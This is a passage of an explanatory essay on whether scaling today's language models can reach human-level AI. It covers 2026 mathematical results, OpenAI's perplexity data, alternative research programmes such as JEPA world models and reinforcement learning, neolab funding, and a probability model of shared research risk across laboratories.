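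Slow learning may also be less of a problem for a company than for a person. An agent might need 500 demonstrations to learn a task that a new employee learns from five. No manager would give 500, but if a hundred offices use copies of the agent for the same task, each has to give only five, and the developer can train the next version on all of them. Developers already release new models every few months, so the company and its models together learn continually even if no single model does. This could not happen in Byrnes's sealed data centre, but real data centres can receive new data from outside.

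This works badly for knowledge that only one customer has, such as how a particular factory handles its unreliable supplier. It also works badly for anything nobody has done before, because there are no demonstrations to collect. Byrnes's test of AGI is of this second kind. The AI must write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He considers this a fair comparison because groups of people have done it. A language model could in principle pass with notes and tools, since the test measures only results, but these substitutes would have to keep working for years.

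### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is the best available test of substitution, because new theorems aren't in the training data and mathematicians soon catch wrong proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. In the same month, an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

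Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, which would tightly limit how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how the Lean community used several independently written checkers to confirm the next day that the code proves the right statement.

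The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prize such problems because solving them should take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If Tao was right, a system that learns much less efficiently than people has now contributed to that kind of advance. Anyone who thought that creative mathematics needed human-like learning has to give up premise 4 for mathematics or explain what else supplied the missing capacity.

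One of the two candidates is Alpöge. According to the note that accompanied the proof, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found the full-scale setting that resembled it. Claude then took over more and more of the work, and near the end "far outpaced" Alpöge. The work took about six weeks. In a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. As a continual learner, Alpöge may have provided the judgement that built up from week to week. OpenAI's October results mostly lack this human contribution, but answering a single prompt takes much less continuity than a six-week project.

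The other candidate is Lean. The models playing Earthborne Rangers let contradictions pile up in their notes, but Lean files are notes that a checker rejects if a step doesn't follow. The Riemann proof occupies 175,187 such files, and Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments in them, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). An external memory held the project together, rather than a human one, and it could grow so large because the software kept errors out. Byrnes regards this dependence on a checker as a difference from human mathematicians, who managed for thousands of years without one. For premise 4, the difference matters only where no checker exists, which is the case for most work. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

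These results are also relevant to Byrnes's imaginary textbook. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October, and the proof builds on ideas that were then new. If Claude's weights stayed frozen during those weeks, as they do in Anthropic's products, the model used recent concepts fluently from its context window. But the proof also draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which would have been in Claude's training data. Using a few new ideas in a familiar field is a much easier test than working in an entirely unfamiliar science. Mowshowitz mentions another OpenAI paper that may have built a new theory instead of solving an existing problem, though a dispute about uncited earlier work makes this uncertain.

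Outsiders don't know how either company's system was built, though both are probably large transformers trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. If either used some new form of memory or weight updating, its success would be evidence for a modified recipe, not for scaling alone.

Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Byrnes had used it in *Foom & Doom 1* to answer the objection that if a much better kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it by now. He pointed out that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, and that a proof might still turn out to be simple in hindsight. The proof doesn't refute him, because he did not predict that language models would fail to find one. It slightly weakens his comparison, because the first proof is far from simple, although Alpöge expects others to shorten it enormously.

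### OpenAI's perplexity curve

Whether scaling still brings gains is a separate question from whether it can supply any particular capacity. Two days after the Riemann proof, OpenAI published rare evidence on the first question. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported how well the company's pre-trained models predict text before any post-training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) count 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

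The published figure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss that pre-training reduces. Perplexity is *e* raised to that number, and can be read as the number of equally likely options that would produce the same uncertainty.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model in use when OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs began | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

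Small differences in loss add up over a long text. Lowering the average loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a correct file of 1,000 tokens about 10⁶⁵ times as probable. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki links productive step-by-step reasoning to GPT-4's level of loss, and major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity to levels below 0.8. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and he expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. A defender of scaling can reasonably use this against premise 3, since critics who say that a capacity will never emerge have no better theory of emergence than anyone else. This argument does not apply to lasting changes to the weights.

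Cotra and Denain calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 by this measure, although almost three years separated them. OpenAI's progress in that period must have come mostly from post-training and reasoning. This fits Epoch AI's index of overall capability, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. So post-training and reasoning drove progress while gains from pretraining slowed, and those gains have now picked up again.

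Several things could distort the curve. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test sample is small. Developers have also been adjusting how much code they train on, so part of the recent drop may reflect more training on code rather than broader ability. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists OpenAI's caveats, including that reasoning doesn't lower perplexity and that nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach.

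The chart also plots loss against time, whereas Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have preferred computing power. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the computing power, but this is a rough estimate because the exponent varies with the data. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research as well as computing power. The curve is good evidence that pre-training has not plateaued, but it can't show that scaling alone was responsible.

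Gains on tests don't always carry over to other work. Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers have not trained models for that setting. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models can reliably complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied. Scaling still improves models, but it helps most where developers can generate practice tasks and check the answers.

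### What experts have said about scaling

The most quoted survey on this question is by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which surveyed 475 people, mostly researchers, for a report published in March 2025. When asked about "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI, 76 per cent thought success unlikely or very unlikely. The question's wording doesn't specify what counts as a current approach. A respondent who expected transformers with better memory to reach AGI could have answered "unlikely", and so could one who expected something unrelated to neural networks to do so. The survey was also conducted within a few months of the first reasoning models, before any of the results above. It is good evidence that most researchers in early 2025 doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI, but it doesn't show how many expected the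 transformer to fail.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that scaling won't produce AGI. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, written in early 2026, he cites a talk in which OpenAI's chief executive bet that there is "another new architecture to find". Altman expected it to be as large an improvement as the transformer was over LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before. Marcus treats this as an admission that scaling has failed, but Altman may have meant only that a better architecture exists, not that one is necessary. Either way, it is hard to describe OpenAI as permanently committed to today's transformer.

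Marcus also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever among those who no longer believe in pure scaling, but their positions differ. Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, and that current methods would keep improving but still fall short. Hassabis said the following month that laboratories must push scaling as far as possible, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. He suspected, however, that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. Sutskever's view is a reason to fund something other than scaling, while Hassabis's supports doing other research alongside it.

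Pachocki also expects new ideas, but thinks AI will help to find them. He says AI research could produce many fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, because simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. Byrnes also believes that a fairly simple idea is waiting to be found, but expects language models to be no more than useful tools in the search. The mathematical results make Pachocki's forecast more plausible for some ideas than for others. A researcher can test a new way of pre-training by measuring whether the loss falls, which gives an AI system quick and clear feedback, much as Lean does. It takes far longer to find out whether a system will still learn effectively after ten years on the job.

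## Research programmes that follow another path

Some researchers who doubt that the present recipe can be fixed are building alternatives, a few with more than a billion dollars each. The publication Transformer describes two separable bets behind most of this work. One is that AI needs a world model to predict the effects of its actions. The other is that AI should learn from its own experience through reinforcement learning, without human data. Smaller groups want to combine neural networks with explicit rules, or to find out how the brain learns and build systems that learn the same way. These programmes aim at capacities that today's systems lack or only partly have, but they replace different parts of the recipe, and most could keep the transformer architecture.

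### Predicting a representation instead of raw data

Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network in the 1980s and then spent 12 years at Meta, proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. His starting point is that video is harder to predict than text. A language model handles uncertainty by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is feasible because there are only about 100,000 of them, but a video has too many possible next frames to list.

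In a film of a car driving past a tree, the car's path is predictable but the movement of each leaf is not. A model that predicts pixels is trained to get both right. JEPA avoids this by predicting a representation, a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from the video. If the encoder omits the leaves, the model is not penalised for failing to predict them.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the largest robot test of the idea, carried out at Meta. They blank out patches of a video and train the network to minimise

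loss = ‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here *x* is the video with patches missing, *y* is the complete video, and *m* marks where the missing patches were. *E* is the encoder, *P* is a second network, the predictor, and *Ē* is a copy of the encoder that supplies the targets. The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences over only the missing patches. If the predictor gives (0.2, 0.7) for a patch and the target is (0.3, 0.5), the loss is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

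### Why representations collapse

This objective has an easy but useless solution. The encoder can turn every video into the same list of zeros, and the predictor can then predict zeros. The loss is zero, but the representation contains no information. Researchers call this collapse. It can happen in JEPA because the network being trained also produces the targets. A language model can't collapse in this way because its targets are the actual words of the text, which training doesn't change.

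V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by updating *Ē* indirectly. Gradient descent adjusts only *E* and *P*, while the weights of *Ē* follow a slow moving average of those of *E*. This works in practice, but researchers do not fully understand why. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compare the field's many such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole and propose a single penalty instead, called SIGReg:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × SIGReg

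The penalty is small when the representations of different inputs spread out evenly in all directions with a bell-shaped density. Checking this in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so the method projects the representations onto many random lines and tests whether they form a bell curve on each one. If every input has the same representation, the projections form a spike on every line and the penalty is large. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

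Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used this loss to train a small world model directly from pixels. The model has 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one graphics chip. Its developers had to tune only one setting, compared with six for the closest earlier method. But in November 2026, Das and Chaudhari argued in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg doesn't achieve the even cloud in practice and that an even cloud is the wrong target. With a looser penalty, they reached the same accuracy on a standard image collection in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. JEPA's developers still disagree about their training objective, whereas developers of language models have used almost the same one since GPT-2.

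### What V-JEPA 2 did with robots

Assran and colleagues first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements. The predictor learned to predict the encoder's representation of the video after a given movement.

To use the arm, an operator supplies a photograph of the desired result. The software tries out 800 possible movements in the model and keeps those whose predicted representation is closest to that of the photograph. It then samples new movements similar to those, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats. Planning each movement takes 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a rival model that predicts video.

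The team tested the arm in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared the arm's performance with that of Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
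| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The arm did better at picking up and placing objects than at grasping alone, although it can't move an object without grasping it, so these percentages are rough. The researchers also helped by trying several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked and, for the pick-and-place tasks, by supplying photographs of two intermediate steps, so the model did not have to work out the order. The results are still good evidence that a model can learn to control a robot from few hours of robot data if it has first trained on a great deal of video. Only the second stage of training needs little data, much as a language model can learn a new task from a few examples after training on trillions of words.

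*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at LeCun's company AMI Labs, tries to remove the need for intermediate photographs. It stacks several JEPAs, each predicting in steps twice as long as those of the one below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and each level sets the next goal for the level beneath it. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18 per cent of the time with one level, 39 per cent with two and 73 per cent with three. The higher levels dropped the position of the robot's legs and kept its position in the maze, which is the kind of abstraction LeCun had hoped for. A fourth level lowered the score to 63 per cent, and on a block-pushing task even a third level worsened the results, probably because the training clips were too short.

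All of these models use a transformer for the predictor, and most use one for the encoder too. Balestriero and LeCun also trained older convolutional networks with their loss. JEPA therefore replaces the present recipe's training objective but does not require a particular architecture. A company could switch to it and still use the transformer, the dominant design.

### Do prediction errors compound?

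In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors made a broader case against relying on one approach in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even human intelligence is specialised. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen, they say, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him. They would replace AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills, which makes sample efficiency central.

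The paper also states that "homogeneity kills research". It argues that shared tools and benchmarks make it easier to work on language models that write one token at a time, so researchers explore fewer alternatives and may settle on a method that is best only among similar methods. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure whether research has slowed. Shared tools also speed up work on the common approach, so the net effect could be positive or negative. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer world models but do not insist on any architecture, and they warn against expecting a single paradigm to win.

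Their main technical evidence that language models are a poor place to settle is that errors grow exponentially with length. The paper takes this from a 2024 lecture by LeCun. If each token has a chance *e* of being wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in 1,000 tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts.

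The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines. If each line had an independent chance of ruining the proof, Claude would have needed an error rate below one in 25 million lines to have even odds of success. That calculation assumes mistakes are permanent, but when Claude made mistakes, Lean rejected them and Claude tried again. At an error rate of one in 100 steps, a 1,000-step task has about a one in 23,000 chance of success if no errors are repaired. If the system finds and repairs 99.9 per cent of its errors, the chance rises to 99 per cent. Reasoning models also recheck their own work without an outside program, though less reliably.

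So the claim is wrong as a general law about language models, but errors do accumulate where nothing catches them. For example, contradictions accumulated in the notes that models kept while playing Earthborne Rangers. LeCun's own approach has the same problem. Assran, Maes, Zhang and their colleagues all report that errors accumulate when a JEPA predicts many steps ahead from its own predictions. V-JEPA 2 limits this by having the robot make one movement and then look again through its camera, which provides a check on errors roughly as Lean does for a mathematician.

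### Learning from experience alone

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind and left to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. According to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, Silver calls human data a fossil fuel. The current approach already includes a lot of reinforcement learning, but only after a model has been trained on trillions of words, a step Silver proposes to remove.

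The best evidence for reinforcement learning comes from board games. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and the rules of Go, and played against itself. After about three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, as Znews recounts in *AI làm chao đảo bàn cờ vây*. AlphaZero did the same in chess within four hours, and MuZero succeeded without being told the rules. MuZero had to learn how a game responds to each move, so it combined reinforcement learning with a world model.

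Games suit this method unusually well. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, the model learned nothing from questions it always got wrong. A model with random weights would get every question wrong, so it would have nothing to learn from. In self-play, the opponent is as weak as the learner, so one of them still wins, and the winner's moves are worth reinforcing. The computer can also play millions of games at almost no cost. A model learning to run a company would have no equally weak copy of itself to compete against, and the result might take ten years to arrive. Silver's team would have to find environments as rich as the real world that still give frequent feedback.

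Richard Sutton doubts that such environments can be built in software. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab, whose agents are meant to keep learning for as long as they run. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations. Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". Of all these projects, Oak Lab's focuses most directly on continual learning, and it is the one that would test Byrnes's claim that frozen networks can't do what a real learner does.

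Neither company's goal requires giving up deep learning or even the transformer. AlphaGo Zero, for example, was a deep neural network. Both companies would drop pre-training on human text, and Oak Lab would also stop freezing the weights before release.

### Neurosymbolic systems

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. Han and McClelland's chess-player ranking shows what the rules could add. Where their fine-tuned models failed to reverse the facts they had memorised, a symbolic program needs only two rules:

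1. If A is better than B, then B is worse than A.
2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

These rules give the right answer for all ten pairs of people, in either order, from the four facts in the lesson. They work just as well for names the program has never seen. The approach is meant to provide this kind of exact transfer from very little data.

The difficulty is expressing the world in symbols. Transformer recounts that the medical if-then rules of the 1970s left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. Neural networks are good at that kind of knowledge, which is why combining them with symbolic systems is attractive. The network can recognise the situation or propose a step, and the symbolic part can apply the rules or check the result.

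By this description, some of the most impressive results of 2026 were neurosymbolic. Claude proposed steps of the Riemann proof and Lean checked them, and GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to model the games in ARC-AGI-3. In both cases the neural part was a language model made in the usual way, and the symbolic part was a tool. Researchers who wanted symbols inside the network itself may not count these results as a success for their programme. But they show that neurosymbolic AI can depart less from current methods than the other programmes do, and the large laboratories have already partly adopted it.

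### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes expects the largest change. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. His evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes believes that the cortex starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything. Its building instructions fit in the genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same design, without modification, produced farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.

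This is a strong argument that a much more sample-efficient learner is possible, but weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple enough to find soon. Although the genome is small next to the weights of a leading model, it still has room for a very complicated program, and it evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the six layers of the cortex do, and Byrnes himself notes that these theories contradict one another and that the simulations based on them are toy models.

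A common objection is that such an algorithm would be so valuable that somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive long after they became possible, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025. These are not close comparisons, because few people were trying to improve suitcases, whereas researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars on the brain. His better example is causal inference, which confused capable statisticians for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. Pachocki's remark that simple ideas in deep learning have gone unnoticed for years also supports him. The objection is a good reason to expect the search to be hard, but it can't rule out an algorithm that the brain shows to be possible.

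Byrnes describes a successor to the language model that would replace the transformer, pre-training and perhaps deep learning. He guesses that it could be trained to human level on about one consumer graphics card. No working system exists to test this on, and Byrnes is not trying to build one. He hopes that those who are trying won't succeed until somebody knows how to make the result safe.

### Money and computing power

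Investors have put several billion dollars into "neolabs", start-ups that are led by well-known researchers and often have no product. LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Kahn (2026) calls this Europe's largest seed investment ever.

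Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has much more funding. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to invest $5 billion. FutureSearch puts the company's total funding at about $8 billion, for a staff of around 50. The company has no product. It told Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, that the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Because it keeps its methods secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is betting against the transformer, against pre-training on text, or only against how other laboratories use them.

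Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable will use the same new generation of Nvidia chips through Google's cloud service. Programmes that reject the recipe can therefore run on hardware built for it, which is further evidence that the industry's investment in chips does not lock it into language models.

In 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated when each of six neolabs would first have a frontier model. It counts a model as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index. For a laboratory that releases nothing, a model counts if reporting and independent experts establish that it is that good. Each forecast below gives the median, with the 10th to 90th percentile range in brackets.

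| Laboratory | Raised so far | Computing power, end of 2028 (gigawatts) | First frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8bn | 0.29 (0.06–1.09) | April 2031 (Nov 2027–July 2039) |
| Reflection AI | about $4.6bn | 0.12 (0.01–0.6) | Oct 2031 (June 2028–never) |
| Thinking Machines | over $2bn | 0.9 (0.15–1.8) | Jan 2032 (July 2028–June 2041) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1bn | 0.16 (0.025–0.75) | Oct 2036 (Aug 2029–never) |
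| Discovery Loop | first round not closed | 0.21 (0.01–1.15) | Jan 2038 (June 2029–never) |
| AMI Labs | about $1bn | 0.028 (0.003–0.21) | June 2039 (Sept 2030–never) |

OpenAI's Stargate data centres are heading towards ten gigawatts, more than 300 times the median estimate for AMI. Three of the six companies are also not pursuing a different kind of AI. Thinking Machines and Reflection release large language models, and FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research, to rely mainly on other companies' models. Only about an eighth of the roughly $17 billion raised has gone to AMI and Ineffable, the two that openly reject training on human text as the main route.

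FutureSearch concludes that investors in neolabs must expect language models to plateau, since otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic will build superintelligence first. That doesn't quite follow, because an investor may accept a small chance of a very large return, or expect a larger company to buy the start-up, which Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* considers possible. And if Byrnes is right about how little computing power the next paradigm needs, the column of gigawatts is weak evidence of who will find it.

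The June 2039 date for AMI needs the most careful reading, because it forecasts when AMI will do well on text-only leaderboards, which AMI is not trying to do. FutureSearch points out that these leaderboards don't measure a world-model company's success. If AMI's software were running half of the world's warehouse robots in 2032, AMI might still have no model in the top five.

LeCun's own forecast is far bolder. Tech Brew (2025) quotes him as saying that within three to five years world models will be the dominant AI architecture and "nobody in their right mind" will use today's kind of language model. Anderson and Tushman's test requires a design to account for a majority of new products for four years, so world models would need that majority by the end of 2026 to count as dominant by the end of 2030. They currently fall far short of a majority among general-purpose models. It is easier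 to believe that they will become standard for robots by the end of 2030.

### World models inside the large laboratories

If that happens, companies that already lead in language models may win. Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world", according to Transformer. Google has since released Project Genie, which lets people create virtual worlds and play in them (Osawa, *China's Response To Google's Genie*). Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent each released a world model within two weeks in April 2026 (Olson, 2026, *ChatGPT and Claude?*).

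Most of these systems generate video, which LeCun thinks a world model should avoid. One clear advantage of generated video is that people can compare it with what really happens. PAN 2, an open-source model from a university in Abu Dhabi, tries to combine the benefits of both approaches. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that the model predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA does, and then turns the result back into video. Rebuilding the video also guards against collapse, because a representation that is the same for every scene can't be turned back into different scenes.

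A good simulator could also provide the environments that Silver's approach needs, since an agent can practise in a generated world without breaking anything. Google has the simulator, a leading language model and a long record in reinforcement learning, so it could combine all three without making its survival depend on any of them. When LeCun left Meta, the company said it planned to work with his start-up.

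## Research risk when most laboratories follow one path

Research risk is the chance that a line of research fails to deliver what its funders paid for. It is separate from commercial risk, the chance that the result works but nobody buys it. A company's research risk depends on its goal. If its investors paid for a program that writes useful code, the company has already delivered one, but if they paid for human-level AI, it still carries the risk, however well its current products sell.

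A firm's research risk is the chance that its own project fails, while the field's is the chance that every project fails. When an industry adopts a dominant design, a firm's risk can fall while the field's rises. A follower can copy a proven method and hire people who have used it. Arcee AI, for example, built a transformer that performed almost identically to another company's model of similar size. But a method that reliably produces good chatbots may not lead to human-level AI, in which case every firm that relies on it would fall short. This would be a common-cause failure, in which many projects fail at once because they rest on the same assumption, much as one flood can disable all of a hospital's backup generators if they are all in the basement.

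### An illustration with five laboratories

The numbers in this example are invented. Five laboratories want to build human-level AI. At first each follows a different path and has a 30 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. All five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent, so the field has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

One path then starts to look better than the rest, and all five laboratories adopt it. With probability 0.6 the path suffices, meaning that a laboratory can reach the goal by following it. If it does, each laboratory succeeds with probability 0.8, depending on its own skill and luck. If it doesn't, they all fail. Each laboratory now has a 48 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.8), but the field's chance is

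0.6 × (1 − 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.60

Each laboratory is now more likely to succeed, yet the chance that all of them fail has risen from 17 to 40 per cent. Of each laboratory's 52 per cent risk of failure, 40 points come from the risk that the shared path is bad and 12 from the laboratory's own possible mistakes. Having more laboratories protects the field against individual mistakes but not against a bad path, so the field's chance of success cannot exceed 60 per cent, however many laboratories there are.

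Now one laboratory moves to an independent path with a 10 per cent chance of success:

1 − [1 − 0.6 × (1 − 0.2⁴)] × 0.9 ≈ 0.64

| Arrangement | Chance for each laboratory | At least one succeeds | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate paths | 30% | 83% | 17% |
| All five on the shared path | 48% | 60% | 40% |
| Four on the shared path, one elsewhere | 48% for four, 10% for one | 64% | 36% |

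Moving the fifth laboratory from the shared path to the new one raises its contribution to the field's chance of success from less than 0.1 percentage points to four. But the move also cuts the laboratory's own chance from 48 to 10 per cent, and few investors would accept that for the good of the field.

### What the gain depends on

The gain from moving one laboratory off the shared path depends heavily on how likely that path is to suffice. Someone who agrees with Byrnes about language models might put the likelihood at 10 per cent, in which case the move raises the field's chance of success from 10 to 19 per cent. Someone impressed by OpenAI's perplexity curve might put it at 90 per cent, in which case the move adds less than one percentage point.

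The example also assumes that the new path is independent of the shared one, but real alternatives rarely are. LeCun's world models and Silver's reinforcement learning both use deep neural networks. If the new path can work only when the shared one does, because both need deep learning to be enough, moving a laboratory to it leaves the field's chance of success at just under 60 per cent. If the new path can work only when the shared one fails, the field's chance rises to 70 per cent. An unusual project therefore does not necessarily protect the field. If the shared path fails because the weights are frozen, a laboratory that tries a new attention layer but still pre-trains on text and freezes the weights offers little protection. Oak Lab offers more in that case, because its agents are meant to keep learning.

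Finally, in the example, one success is enough. But if people want several competing suppliers of human-level AI, the expected number of successes also matters, and the move lowers it from 2.4 to about 2.0.

### The division of scientific labour

Philosophers have studied the same conflict in science. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether researchers who each make the sensible choice might together make a bad one. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, still developed Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology benefited, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable on the evidence of the time.

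In Kitcher's model, *N* researchers choose between two methods of finding the structure of a molecule. If *n* of them use a method, it succeeds with probability

p(n) = p (1 − e^(−kn))

Here *p* is the method's chance with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra workers. The five-laboratory example is a case of this formula, with *p* = 0.6 and *k* = 1.61. The best number to assign to the better method is

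n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If the other method has *p₂* = 0.125, which gives a single laboratory its 10 per cent chance, *n* is almost exactly three, so two of the five laboratories should switch to it. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, which puts the field's chance of success at 72 per cent. If the methods are instead independent, the best split is the same but the chance is 64 per cent.

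Kitcher argues that the desire for fame can lead some researchers to leave the better method. Suppose that researchers want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If five laboratories follow the shared path, each has a 12 per cent chance. As more join, each one's chance shrinks, until a less promising method with fewer competitors offers a better chance of winning. Researchers who care only about fame may therefore distribute themselves more sensibly than those who care only about using the best method. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens uses similar reasoning to explain why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that this rule distributes effort among research programmes in a way that benefits society.

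A prize may still leave too many researchers on the same path. In the five-laboratory example, the field would gain if even the third laboratory took a different path, but a laboratory that wants only the prize would not leave until at least 14 were on the shared one. Hopenhayn and Squintani describe the general problem in *On the Direction of Innovation*. Part of what an entrant to a popular area gains comes from lowering everyone else's chance of winning, so the area can attract more researchers than it should. In the example, the fifth laboratory has a 12 per cent chance of the prize but raises the chance that anybody succeeds by less than 0.1 percentage points.

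Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of researchers. In this version of the model, if a method needs 100 researchers to reach its full potential, 50 achieve half of it but 10 achieve less than 3 per cent. No researcher then gains by switching from the leading method alone, so a large community can keep using it even though everyone would benefit if some worked on another method. Kitcher's remedy is for the head of a laboratory to switch methods and take the staff along. The neolabs do something like this, since a billion dollars can pay a whole team to change direction at once.

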